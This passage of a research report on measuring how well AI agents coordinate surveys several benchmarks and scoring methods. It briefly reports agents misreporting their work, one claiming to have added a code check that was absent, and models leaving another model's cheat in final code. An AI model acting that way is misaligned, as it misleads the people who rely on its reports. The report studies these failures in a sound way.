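Technical infrastructure could fill some of these gaps, for example by linking each agent to a principal who is accountable for it. But in September 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* still listed standardised agent identifiers and model registries as things to develop. It is unclear how many agents now carry an identifier that a partner can check, which protocols agents from different companies share, or whether any record of an agent's past behaviour transfers between platforms.

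An assessor has to establish these facts for the particular group and then test whether they matter, for example by letting agents return under new names in half of the runs. If agents keep their promises just as often in those runs as in the others, the identifiers are not making them cooperate.

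## Testing whole groups: AI teams and people working with AI systems

An assessor who has measured all five dimensions still has to test the whole group, because the dimensions affect one another. Suppose a joint task succeeds only if goals, communication, commitments, transparency and institutions all work, and each works 90% of the time, independently of the others. The group then succeeds only 59% of the time. But if one dimension can make up for another, as when a good convention replaces messages, the group may do much better than an assessor would expect from its weakest score.

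Such a test is simple to run, because the group does a task and the assessor records the result. Interpreting the result is harder, because the assessor needs to know what would have happened without coordination.

### Three comparisons

| Compare the group with | What the difference shows |
|---|---|
| One agent that has all the work and all the information | What the group gains or loses by dividing the work |
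| Its best single member | Whether the group does better than that member would alone |
| The same members, unable to interact | What the interaction adds |

A group can do better than its best member but worse than a majority vote without discussion. Suppose three agents answer 100 questions and get 65, 65 and 70 right on their own. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote without discussion gets about 74 right. If they discuss each question before voting and get 72 right, the group beats its best member by 2 but gets about 2 fewer right than it would have without discussion.

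An assessor learns little from comparing a group with its best member when each member has only part of the information. No member could finish the task alone, so even a badly coordinated group would do better than its best member. A better comparison is with a single agent that receives all the information, as in Silo-Bench.

In the formula for coordination capacity, the result without interaction can serve as the baseline, and the result of one agent with everything can stand in for the best achievable result. The latter is only a rough substitute, because a good group may beat a single agent.

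### Holding computation equal

Teams usually use more computation than a single agent, and extra computation can improve results without any coordination. A debate in which five agents each answer twice takes ten model calls, and in the second round each agent also has to read the other four answers. *PACE* gives a formula for how many independent answers from one agent would use the same number of tokens:

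*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

Here *K* is the number of agents, *T* is the number of rounds, and *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in a single call. If the answer makes up half the tokens, five agents debating for two rounds use as many tokens as 20 independent answers. A fair test would therefore compare the debate with a vote over 20 answers.

The choice of comparison can reverse a result. *PACE* reanalyses an experiment by Choi and colleagues (2025) that covered 14 combinations of model and benchmark. On average, debate was right 71.5% of the time, which was better than a single attempt (67.0%) but worse than a simple vote over the five agents' opening answers (74.7%). The vote also used less computation, because it needed only the first round of the debate.

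This pattern was common in the nine studies that *PACE* examined. In 123 comparisons, a team beat one quick attempt by a single agent. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single agent could answer several times.

Assessors can rarely match computation exactly, because it includes tokens, money, time, the number of attempts and the use of tools, but an exact match is often unnecessary. To show that interaction helps, they need the team to beat a baseline that uses at least as much computation. To show that it does not help, they need only a baseline that does at least as well with no more computation than the team. They should choose which resources to match before seeing the results.

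If all agents have the same information, their messages cannot add any. Discussion may still help them use that information better, but so might thinking alone for longer. Tests of communication therefore work best when each agent has information that the others need.

### Two agents changing the same code

Developers who work on different features often have to change the same code. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a test built around this problem, with 652 tasks from 12 open-source code repositories. Each task gives two agents one feature apiece to add. The features are compatible, but in 77% of tasks their reference solutions conflict when merged.

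Each agent works in its own copy of the code and sees only the description of its own feature, but the two can exchange messages at any time. When both finish, software merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. In the solo condition, one agent adds both features.

The researchers tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, MiniMax-M2 and two Qwen models. Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent. Each agent could take up to 100 actions, and raising this limit did not help, so a lack of computation does not explain the lower success rate.

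The gap reflects more than poor coordination. A single agent knows both features and sees every change to the code, while paired agents cannot see each other's work. The benchmark also has no results for pairs of human developers, so it doesn't show how well people would do under the same restrictions.

Khatua and colleagues also tested the pairs without letting them exchange messages, and the success rates did not differ significantly. If the result without messages is the baseline, the pairs' score for gains from messaging is close to 0.

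Messages did reduce merge conflicts. When an agent sent a plan in its first turn, conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs, compared with 51.5% otherwise. The agents could agree on who would edit which lines, but they often failed to agree on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided up the lines but never discussed which parameter values to use, and their combined code failed.

To find out why pairs failed, the researchers read 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause:

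- **Expectation (42%).** One agent described its work clearly, but the other carried on as if that work did not exist.
- **Commitment (32%).** An agent did not do what it had promised. One promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged code.
- **Communication (26%).** The agents failed to exchange what they needed to know. One asked which approach its partner preferred and got no answer.

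These causes correspond to mutual transparency, credible commitment and communication, so a group test can help an assessor decide which dimension to examine more closely. But the percentages represent only 21, 16 and 13 runs, too few to rank the causes with confidence.

### Two halves of a map

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Gap*, separate the difficulty of working with split information from the difficulty of working with a partner. The task is to find a path through a maze of six by six squares. They tested 32 models in three conditions:

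- One agent sees the whole map.
- One agent sees two maps, each with about half of the squares hidden, which together show the whole maze.
- Two copies of the model each see one of these maps and have to agree on every move.

The score is the share of the shortest route that the agents complete. If the route has eight steps and they stop two steps from the goal, they score 0.75. Splitting the map lowered the scores of about a third of the models even when one agent had both halves. Nearly all models scored lower when working with a copy of themselves than when working alone with both halves.

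Some pairs failed because they never established common ground on how to describe the map. In one run, one agent gave positions as row then column, while its partner gave the column first. The start and the goal each had the same coordinates in either order, which hid the mismatch.

The order in which the agents spoke also mattered. The table gives the average scores for OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini.

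| Who starts | Partner is o3 | Partner is GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.62 | 0.39 |

When o3 started, it typically described its whole map and stated a coordinate system. When GPT-4.1 mini started with a vaguer message, o3 partly copied that style. In another test, o3 wrote only the opening message before a second copy of the weaker model took over, and this still improved the result substantially. Bringing in o3 later helped less. An assessor should test each pair in both orders, because the same two agents could look much better or worse depending on which one starts.

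### When adding agents stops paying

A team has less to gain when one agent can already do most of the work. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. It is the journal version of *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

The researchers used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents that work independently, agents under a coordinator, agents that communicate with one another, and a hybrid of the last two. The table gives average success rates from the preprint.

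| Task | Single agent | Best reported team |
|---|---|---|
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | 51.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% |

Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. In a check on the software and command-line tasks, this threshold correctly predicted for 94% of configurations whether a team would help. They call it a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle.

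The table supports that caution. Teams gained a little on office tasks, even though the single agent was well above the threshold. On command-line tasks, where the single agent was below the threshold, teams with a coordinator did 19% worse than the single agent. The check on software repairs is also weaker than it seems, because all four kinds of team did worse on average there, so a rule that always advised against a team would probably have done well too.

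The exact threshold is also uncertain because it is the ratio of two estimated coefficients, and the margin of error for one of them includes zero.

Much of the difference between tasks comes from how the work can be divided. In financial analysis, agents could examine news, company filings and business operations at the same time. In the planning task, each step depended on the one before. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the item. A team assigned separate agents to look up the recipe and to check an inventory that everyone could already see.

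*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* matched the maximum number of steps but did not fully equalise computation, because the teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent. The teams' losses are more convincing because they occurred despite this extra token use. Their gains are less convincing, since a single agent with the same number of tokens might have improved too.

*PACE* uses a simple model to show that discussion itself can limit a team's accuracy. Suppose each round of discussion corrects 20% of the agents who are wrong and misleads 10% of those who are right. If half of the agents start out right, accuracy rises from 50% to 55%. If 80% start out right, it falls to 76%, because the round misleads more agents than it corrects. Accuracy rises when it is below 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), or 67%, and falls when it is above that. This threshold would be higher if the agents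 misled one another less often.

Teams can also do worse than a single agent even when that agent is weak. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tested the rule on agents that help users under a written policy. In the two cases where the rule predicted a gain from a team, the team did 13 and 22 percentage points worse. Users revealed what they needed one turn at a time, so the team could not divide the work in advance. Every action also had to pass through the agent talking to the user. The planning agent never saw the tool descriptions, so a better-designed team might have lost by less.

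### Testing one teammate at a time

A team's overall result does not show which member caused a failure. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) therefore changes one model and keeps the rest of the team as constant as possible. Its Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark, published in November 2026, has 240 tasks based on sources such as accident reports, medical cases and recorded negotiations.

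The model does three versions of each task, first alone with all the facts, then in a team of two to five where nothing goes wrong, and then in a team where one member creates a problem. That member follows a script with several branches, so every model faces the same difficulty but can still influence what happens next. Only tasks that a model can solve alone count towards its score.

The researchers tested 18 models. The table shows some of the results at each model's default setting, as percentages.

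| Model | Team without a problem | Team with a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.8 | 76.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.9 | 76.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.9 | 71.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 88.1 | 59.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.1 | 39.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 64.6 | 19.1 |

Gemini 4 Argon scored highest, at 82.2, when it used more reasoning. The five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did very well at refusing unsafe requests and reporting misconduct, but they passed only 45% of the tests in which a colleague became upset and withdrew.

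They also gave way in negotiations. In one, two groups of campers had to divide food, water and firewood. Claude Opus 5.5 found the best split, worth a combined 39 points, but accepted one worth 37 when the other negotiator threatened to leave. Under this kind of pressure, the leading models reached the best deal in only 14% of runs, compared with 84% when the other negotiator behaved normally.

The rate of perfect deals makes the loss look larger than it was. The deals these models accepted under pressure still averaged 95% of the best possible total. An assessor interested in the share of gains a group realises should report points as well as the success rate.

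Models failed for different reasons in different tasks. When they failed to help a struggling colleague or to pick up a task that nobody owned, they usually had not noticed the need. In negotiations, they objected at least once in 86% of the runs in which they eventually gave in. Better monitoring of the team's work might help models notice what needs doing, but it would not stop a model from accepting a deal it has already recognized as bad.

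The leading models also did worse when they took over work in which an earlier model had cheated, passing 81% of these tasks compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. In most of the failed coding tasks, the model left the cheat in the final code. Testing every model from a fresh start would miss this problem in a group where agents hand work to one another.

### Why results differ, and what newer models change

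Several of these results seem to conflict. In CooperBench, pairs succeeded about half as often as a single agent, while teams in the experiments by Kim and colleagues did only 2% to 15% worse on average on software repairs. Both studies included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models. A likely reason for the difference is that the teams in the study by Kim and colleagues worked on one problem in a shared environment, while the pairs in CooperBench had to merge two features written in separate copies of the code.

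The results for o3 differ even more. Two copies scored 0.88 in the mazes, but groups of ten in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* reached only 17% of a cooperative script's result. The mazes required both agents to agree on every move, whereas agents in the larger groups could work on their own tasks and neglect requests from others. Small rewards for sharing information helped capable models that had been withholding it. Explicit instructions on how to work together roughly doubled the results of models that struggled with the task itself.

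Stronger models can coordinate better and still gain less from a team, because a single agent already succeeds more often. If one agent succeeds 50% of the time, a team can add up to 50 percentage points, but if it succeeds 90% of the time, a team can add at most 10, however well its members work together. The gain from adding agents is therefore a poor measure of how well they coordinate.

Newer models have narrowed some of the gap. When the five leading models in the Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark worked in a team without a problem, they still solved 96% to 98% of the tasks they could do alone. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, which are also current models, solved only about 85%, so a recent model does not necessarily work well in a team. These tasks differ from the mazes and the coding tasks, where the published results come from older models. Measuring how much those gaps have closed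 would require testing new models on the same tasks.

More reasoning does not remove the remaining weaknesses either. Five of the six models tested at a higher reasoning setting scored 2.7 to 5.7 points higher. The models became better at taking initiative and responding to upset colleagues, but they also gave in more easily during conflicts.

### Testing for synergy between agents

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tests whether agents depend on one another or simply work side by side, which success rates do not show. It looks for synergy, which is information that agents' actions carry together but not separately.

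For example, suppose two people each toss a fair coin, and an observer wants to know whether the coins match. One coin gives no information about this, but both together give the full answer, which is one bit of synergy. If two people read the same thermometer, either reading is enough, so the information is redundant. If only one person has a thermometer, that person's information is unique. The total for two sources, A and B, is

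total = unique to A + unique to B + redundant + synergy

The data show how much information A carries, how much B carries and how much both carry together. These three figures aren't enough to find the four unknowns (redundancy, the part unique to A, the part unique to B, and synergy), so the researcher also needs a definition of redundancy. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) describes one common choice, which sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two individual amounts. If A carries 0.3 bits, B 0.2 and both together 0.6, then 0.2 bits are redundant, 0.1 are unique to A, none are unique to B, and 0.3 are synergy. A different definition could divide the same 0.6 bits differently.

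Riedl applied the idea to a guessing game. Ten agents each propose a whole number, and the total has to match a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate and do not know how many others there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten raise their guesses by 5, the total rises by 50 and may overshoot, so groups do better when only some agents change their guesses.

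The analysis has five steps:

1. Subtract an equal share of the target from each guess. With a target of 200, a guess of 26 becomes +6.
2. Sort each agent's values into two categories, high and low.
3. For every pair of agents, calculate the synergy in their current values about their joint values in the next round, and take the median across pairs.
4. Calculate how well the group's current error predicts its next error, then subtract what each agent's value predicts on its own. A positive result means that the whole group carries information that its members do not carry separately.
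5. Check whether three agents together predict the group's next error better than the best pair among them.

The fourth step can miss real synergy because it subtracts shared information once for every agent. Suppose the group's error carries 0.5 bits about the next round, and ten agents each carry the same 0.1 bits. The result is 0.5 − 1.0, or −0.5, even though most of the group's information is not available from any single agent.

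Riedl then repeats the calculations on shuffled data. One shuffle mixes up which agent made each guess, which removes stable roles. Another shifts each agent's guesses in time, which keeps the agent's own pattern but breaks its alignment with the others. If synergy is much higher in the original data than in the shuffled data, chance and individual habits are unlikely to explain the difference.

The groups played under three sets of instructions. In the plain condition, agents received only the rules of the game. In the second, each agent also received a persona with details such as an occupation and personality. The third added an instruction to think about what other agents might do.

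All three conditions showed synergy, but the plain groups coordinated little towards the target. Personas made the agents differ more consistently, with some regularly guessing lower than others. With the added instruction, their differences also complemented one another in ways that helped the group towards its goal. Riedl and Rosas report that neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself. Groups did better when they had both a shared direction and different roles.

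A high synergy reading is therefore not enough to show good coordination. The game also does not test whether a group is better than a single agent, because one agent that controlled the total could find the target by repeatedly halving the range of possible numbers.

In short games, chance patterns can also look like information. Two agents with two categories each have four possible joint states per round, so two consecutive rounds have 16 possible combinations. With only 20 rounds of data, many of these combinations occur rarely or never. By a standard approximation, unrelated values would seem to carry about 0.3 bits of information on average, out of a maximum of 2.

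Riedl reduces this error by using only two categories and adding 0.5 to the count for every combination. Comparing the results with the shuffled data also helps, because the shuffled data contain much of the same error. He also repeats the analysis on only the first 10 or 15 rounds so that games of different lengths are easier to compare. But a game ends when the group finds the target, so the quickest groups still produce the least data.

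### Collective intelligence in human groups

Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues reported a similar pattern in human groups. They had 699 people work in groups of two to five on tasks such as solving puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources. One statistical factor explained more than 40% of the differences between groups on these tasks, and it helped predict how well the groups did on a more complex task.

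Woolley and colleagues called this the collective intelligence factor. It was only weakly related to members' average or highest intelligence. Groups scored higher when their members were better at reading other people's emotions and when they shared speaking turns more equally.

Researchers still disagree about how separate this factor is from individual ability. In 2017, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found that members' intelligence explained most of the differences between groups in their experiments. In 2021, Riedl, Woolley and others analyzed 22 studies covering more than 5,000 people. They found support for a general factor, and found that how groups worked together mattered more than individual skill.

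An assessor can use the same method with AI or mixed groups by giving them several kinds of task and checking whether the scores rise and fall together. If they do, one score may summarise much of a group's performance. The results from Wu and colleagues suggest that this score could hide poor handling of conflict, since models that did better on the other aspects of teamwork tended to do worse in conflicts. That finding concerns individual models, so it would need checking in whole groups.

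### People working with AI systems

A person may do better with an AI system's help even if the system would do better alone. Suppose a person gets 60% of diagnoses right, an AI system gets 80%, and the two together get 75%. The person gains 15 percentage points, but the pair does 5 points worse than the system alone. Researchers often call a gain over the person *augmentation* and use *synergy* only for a gain over whichever of the two does better alone.

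Synergy in this sense is measured by comparing levels of performance, whereas Riedl's information-theoretic test checks for information that is present only in the parties' joint behaviour.

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI systems. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Results were better for creating content than for making decisions. The pairs tended to outperform the better of the two when that was the person, and to fall short of it when that was the AI system. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so their averages are a poor guide to current systems.

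Poor choices about when to trust the system can explain such losses. Suppose the person in the example overrides the system in a random quarter of cases. The pair is then right in 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 60% of cases, or 75%. To do better than 80%, the person has to override the system mainly in cases where it is wrong.

More recent work tries to measure a person's skill at working with AI separately from their skill at the task. In 2025, Christoph Riedl and Ben Weidmann applied a statistical model to data from 667 people who answered questions alone and with an AI system. The model separately estimates each person's ability when working alone and with AI, adjusting for question difficulty. People who were better at understanding others' perspectives did better with AI, but not when working alone.

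Riedl and Rosas point out that many studies still only compare people working with AI to people working without it. This comparison cannot show whether the person contributed anything to the joint result. If the person in the example copied all the system's answers, their score would rise from 60% to 80%, but all the improvement would come from the system.

An assessor should therefore test the person alone, the AI system alone and the two together. To isolate the effect of interaction, the assessor can also combine their independent answers by a fixed rule, such as taking the more confident party's answer. If the pair is no more accurate than the rule, the conversation has added nothing. No one should answer the same question twice, and the order of the conditions should vary, because otherwise the effect of practice could look like a benefit of working together.

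Comparing AI teams with human teams is harder. Wu and colleagues compared their models' results with human studies of similar situations. In 13 recorded negotiations, only one human pair reached the deal with the highest combined value, while the leading models did so in 24% of runs on tasks based on those negotiations. But the people were bargaining for their own points, while the models' goal was the best joint result. In a task about finding the cause of a car crash, 93% of human groups chose the right driver, and so did every leading model when its teammates cooperated. When a teammate went quiet, models chose correctly in only 20% of runs, but that version has no human result for comparison.

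## Combining the readings and checking what they measure

A test of the whole group shows how well its members did together. The five readings should help explain that result and predict how the group will do on other tasks. People choosing between groups will often want one score instead of five, but there is no established rule for combining the readings. Most of the candidate rules below come from work on scoring the general ability of AI systems, which raises the same problem.

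### What each rule assumes

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, puts the common rules into one family. For *n* readings *x*ᵢ, the combined score is

(Σ *x*ᵢᵖ / *n*)^(1/*p*)

The exponent *p* sets how much a high reading can make up for a low one. With *p* = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, and as *p* approaches 0 the score approaches the geometric mean. At *p* = −1 the formula gives the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls further the score approaches the lowest reading.

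| Rule | Calculation | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Add the five readings and divide by five | A gain of 0.1 on one dimension makes up for a loss of 0.1 on any other |
| Geometric mean | Multiply the readings and take the fifth root | Doubling one reading makes up for halving another, but nothing makes up for a zero |
| Weakest link | Take the lowest reading | Strength elsewhere never makes up for the weakest dimension |
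| Task-dependent weights | Average the readings with weights chosen for each kind of task | Dimensions can replace one another at a rate that depends on the task |

The choice matters most when one reading is very low. Fourati applied the formula to published scores for GPT-5 in ten areas of ability, including a zero for storing long-term memories. The model scored 58% by the average, 16% by the geometric mean and 0% by the harmonic mean. The 16% is partly arbitrary, because a geometric mean that includes a zero is always zero, so Fourati replaced the zero with a millionth. Using a thousandth instead would have doubled the score.

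*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) builds its index from a weighted geometric mean, so a zero on any axis makes the whole index zero. The same difficulty would arise with the five readings, because a forecaster's skill and an institution's effect can each be zero or negative. The paper recommends always showing the raw values alongside the index.

### Two invented groups

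The readings in this example are invented. One group is copies of a single model, and the other is three agents that work for rival firms.

| | Copies of one model | Rival firms' agents |
|---|---|---|
| Goal overlap | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Communication | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Credible commitment | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Mutual transparency | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Shared institutions | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| **Average** | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| **Geometric mean** | 0.52 | 0.54 |
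| **Lowest reading** | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The copies rank first by the average and second by the other two rules. In Fourati's formula, the order changes when *p* is about 0.3. Fourati suggests averaging the score over every *p* from −1 to 1, which gives 0.52 for the copies and 0.54 for the rivals. This puts the rivals ahead, but only because of the range of *p* the assessor chose.

Measurement error makes the order even less certain. If every reading has a standard error of 0.05 and the errors are independent, the gap of 0.04 between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.03. The gap between the geometric means is 0.02, with a standard error of about 0.04. An assessor with these readings could not tell which group coordinates better overall.

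### When shared goals make up for weak commitment

None of the first three rules takes account of how the dimensions affect one another. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, a selfish player gains 0.5 by defecting. If each player also cares about the other's payoff, and values it at a fraction *a* of its own, the gain from defecting becomes

0.5 − 1.5*a*

because defecting costs the other player 1.5. The gain disappears once *a* reaches one third. Players who care more than that will cooperate without any promise, so a commitment reading of 0.3 would cost the copies very little on this task.

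Shared goals help less in the Stag Hunt. A selfish player will hunt stag only if it thinks its partner is more than 55% likely to do the same. For a player who values both players' payoffs equally, the threshold is still 27%, so the pair may fail to coordinate unless they can talk or already have a convention. In this game, the copies would depend on communication, for which they have a high reading.

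The copies' weak commitment would matter if the task also involved a supplier who has to deliver before being paid. The supplier does not share the copies' goals and needs a reason to believe they will pay.

Weights can reflect some of these differences between tasks. These weights are also invented:

| Task | Goals | Communication | Commitment | Transparency | Institutions | Copies | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
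| Dividing up a shared job | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| Trading when either side could cheat | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

The second row probably underrates the copies. If they trade only with one another and share goals, they have little reason to cheat, so commitment should count for less for them than for the rivals. A weighted average can't reflect this, because it applies the same weights to both groups. An assessor could instead use the higher of the goal overlap and commitment scores, on the grounds that either can make the parties keep a deal. That gives 0.9 for the copies and 0.8 for the rivals. This rule is only a hypothesis about how the two dimensions combine, and it would need testing on real groups.

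### Whether 0.3 means the same on every dimension

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) separates three questions about any combined score: whether its parts share a scale, whether a gain on one part may offset a failure on another, and whether the total supports a claim about new cases. The rules above answer only the second question.

The five readings do not share a scale. Two parties with unrelated preferences have an alignment of 0.29, while a forecaster who does no better than the base rate has a skill of 0. If the assessor used the alignment formula for pairs, the rivals' 0.3 for goal overlap therefore means their goals are almost unrelated.

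If the assessor rescales goal overlap so that unrelated preferences count as 0 and identical ones still count as 1, the rivals' reading drops from 0.3 to 0.01 and the copies' from 0.9 to 0.86. The geometric mean is now 0.27 for the rivals and 0.52 for the copies, so the order has reversed although neither group has changed. The rivals also now have the lowest single reading.

The average has a different problem. Moving the zero point of one dimension shifts every group's average equally, but stretching the dimension's scale gives it more influence. An assessor therefore has to justify both the zero and the unit of each reading before combining them, and should check whether other reasonable choices change the groups' ranking.

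### Whether to report only the profile

A profile shows the five readings side by side without merging them. Its main advantage over an average is that it shows what to fix. The copies average 0.62 and the rivals 0.58, but the copies need shared rules, while the rivals need ways to inspect one another and perhaps payments that bring their interests closer.

A total can also hide a failure that nothing should offset. In a hypothetical example from Reynolds, a law firm refuses to authorise an AI drafting tool for one type of request if any untraceable citation gets past a lawyer's review, however good the rest of the work is. Similarly, a group whose members rarely keep promises may be unfit for a task where one party has to pay first, even if they communicate perfectly.

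The argument against reporting only a profile is that readers who have to choose between the groups will apply their own weights without stating them. A profile also involves averaging, because each reading summarises many tasks and pairs of parties. One number might summarise the five readings well if they usually rose and fell together, but nobody has measured all five in enough groups to know.

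It seems best to report the profile every time and add a total only for a named kind of task, using weights that have already predicted results on such tasks. The readings also need checks for construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure.

### Stability under rewording

A commitment reading should stay about the same if the assessor renames the options or moves the same game from a market to a hospital. If it changes a lot, it partly measures the wording.

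The average change can be misleading. For example, an agent might keep its promises 70% of the time in each of two scenarios, then 90% of the time in one and 50% in the other after the scenarios are reworded. The average is still 70%, although both results changed. Reynolds recommends reporting the average size of the changes, ignoring their direction, next to the net change. In this example, the average size is 20 percentage points and the net change is 0.

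With real models, the average score can stay nearly the same while results on individual questions change much more. Reynolds describes an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions, covering 32 combinations of model and benchmark. The median net change in score was 0.7 percentage points, but scores on individual questions changed by a median of 6.8 points. An operator usually deploys agents with one set of instructions, and when individual results move this much, a stable average is a poor guide to what those instructions will produce.

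Stability is also not enough, since an agent that breaks the same important promise under every wording has a perfectly stable reading.

### Predicting joint results on new tasks

A more demanding check is to use the readings to predict how groups will do on tasks that were not used in the measurement, then compare the predictions with the results. New tasks are especially important for the institutions reading because it is a difference between two joint results, so using it to predict results on the same tasks would be circular.

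The check needs many groups as well as many tasks. A single group that completes a thousand tasks still has only one profile, which cannot explain why some tasks went better than others. Reynolds makes the same point about benchmarks, where repeating one system's score across hundreds of rows makes the sample look larger than it is. Estimating weights for five dimensions would plausibly take dozens of groups with different readings.

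*Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is the closest published work to such a check. It applied Measurement Layouts, a statistical method that infers a system's abilities from its scores and each task's demands, to the Melting Pot contest. In this contest, 23 teams submitted AI agents that had to deal with unfamiliar partners in simulated two-dimensional worlds. The organisers tested the agents in 51 scenarios the teams had not seen, and recorded which of 16 cooperation demands, such as reciprocity or following conventions, each scenario made.

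Tešić and colleagues kept seven demands, after removing duplicates and any demand that did not go with lower scores. For each demand, their model uses one of two numbers:

- the entry's ability on that demand, if the scenario makes it
- the entry's "base chance", if the scenario does not

It then multiplies the seven numbers to predict the score. An entry with a base chance of 0.95 has a predicted score of 0.95⁷, or 0.70, in a scenario with none of the demands. If the scenario demands reciprocity and the entry's reciprocity ability is 0.5, the predicted score falls to 0.37.

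Multiplying means strength in one ability can't fully make up for weakness in another. Tešić and colleagues assumed multiplication and did not test it against an average, so their results don't show which rule is right for combining abilities.

The inferred profiles showed that contest scores would rank some entries wrongly on cooperation. High-scoring entries tended to have a high base chance, meaning they did well where the scenario demanded no cooperation, while some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions. The winning team had written fixed strategies for particular worlds.

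For most entries, the model predicted scores better than the entry's average did. For several, its predictions were poor, and Tešić and colleagues interpreted only the profiles that explained more than a quarter of the variation in scores. The test was also fairly easy. Most entries had 16 results per scenario, and the researchers fitted the model to 653 of the 816 results. Since 653 is not a multiple of 16, they must have split individual results rather than whole scenarios, so the data used to fit the model included results from some of the scenarios used to test it. Holding out whole scenarios would better test how the profiles carry over to new tasks.

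A valid reading can also be irrelevant to a given task. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* reports that the improvement Romero-Alvarado and colleagues got from adding propensities involved the tendency to answer without enough knowledge. In the benchmarks they used, half of the questions had no answer in the passage. The tendency makes little difference when every question has an answer in the text.

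### Separating coordination from general ability

More capable agents may get better joint results simply because each does its own part better. An assessor can check what the five readings add by predicting joint results twice, first from the members' solo scores and then from those scores together with the readings. If the second prediction is no better on new groups, the readings have added nothing useful beyond general ability.

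Cooperation does seem to differ from general ability. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 classic games. The models had similar coordination rates (62% to 85%) and scores on a competitiveness index (0.28 to 0.38), but their cooperation rates in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

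A model's cooperation was easier to predict from its developer than from its size, reasoning ability or generation. Cooperation also changed so much between versions that a reading for one is weak evidence about the next. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash series it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%.

Overall rates also hid different kinds of cooperation. The models knew that each game of this type had ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games up to the ninth round but never in the tenth, when the opponent could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round.

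The exact figures should be treated with caution. The frontier models played each combination of game and opponent only once, and only against simple programs, such as one that copies its opponent's last move. The smaller models also played one another, so the two ends of the range come from different sets of opponents. This difference is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because right after an opponent cooperated, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 2.1%. The published totals for the number of games are also inconsistent. Affonso planned versions with different cover stories and instructions but did not run them at scale, so the study does not show whether the differences would remain if the prompts were reworded.

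The makeup of general ability changes as new kinds of models appear. Reynolds cites a preliminary analysis of four benchmarks in which one common factor explained 92% of the variation between models in 2023 and 2024, but only 64% once reasoning models were included. An assessor who corrects for ability with an old set of benchmarks may remove something other than general ability.

Another approach is to hold ability constant. *Coordination as Architecture* keeps the model, tools, prompt template and output limit the same and changes only how the agents are organised. Agents running Claude Opus 4.6 forecast 100 prediction markets under five arrangements. The analysis splits the Brier score to show whether the stated probabilities match how often events happen and whether the forecasts distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. Two arrangements with the same total score can differ on these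 two measures.

Three of the five predictions made in advance were correct about the direction of the effect, but no difference between two arrangements remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The arrangements also used different total amounts of computation, which could explain part of any difference.

### Cooperation under pressure

An agent may cooperate well when someone asks it to and much less well when its instructions pull the other way. Shah, Kartik and Karkar (2026), in *Capability Is Not Propensity*, tested this with ten invented local disputes, such as whether to replace parking spaces with bike lanes. To measure capability, they asked the model to propose a fair compromise. To measure propensity, they asked for help with one side's case in three ways:

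- **Open advocacy.** Write a strong statement that is honest about another group's main concern.
- **Subtle pressure.** Give the sharpest framing, keep caveats brief and stop the opposition's concerns from dominating.
- **Overt manipulation.** Make it sound as if reasonable people already agree.
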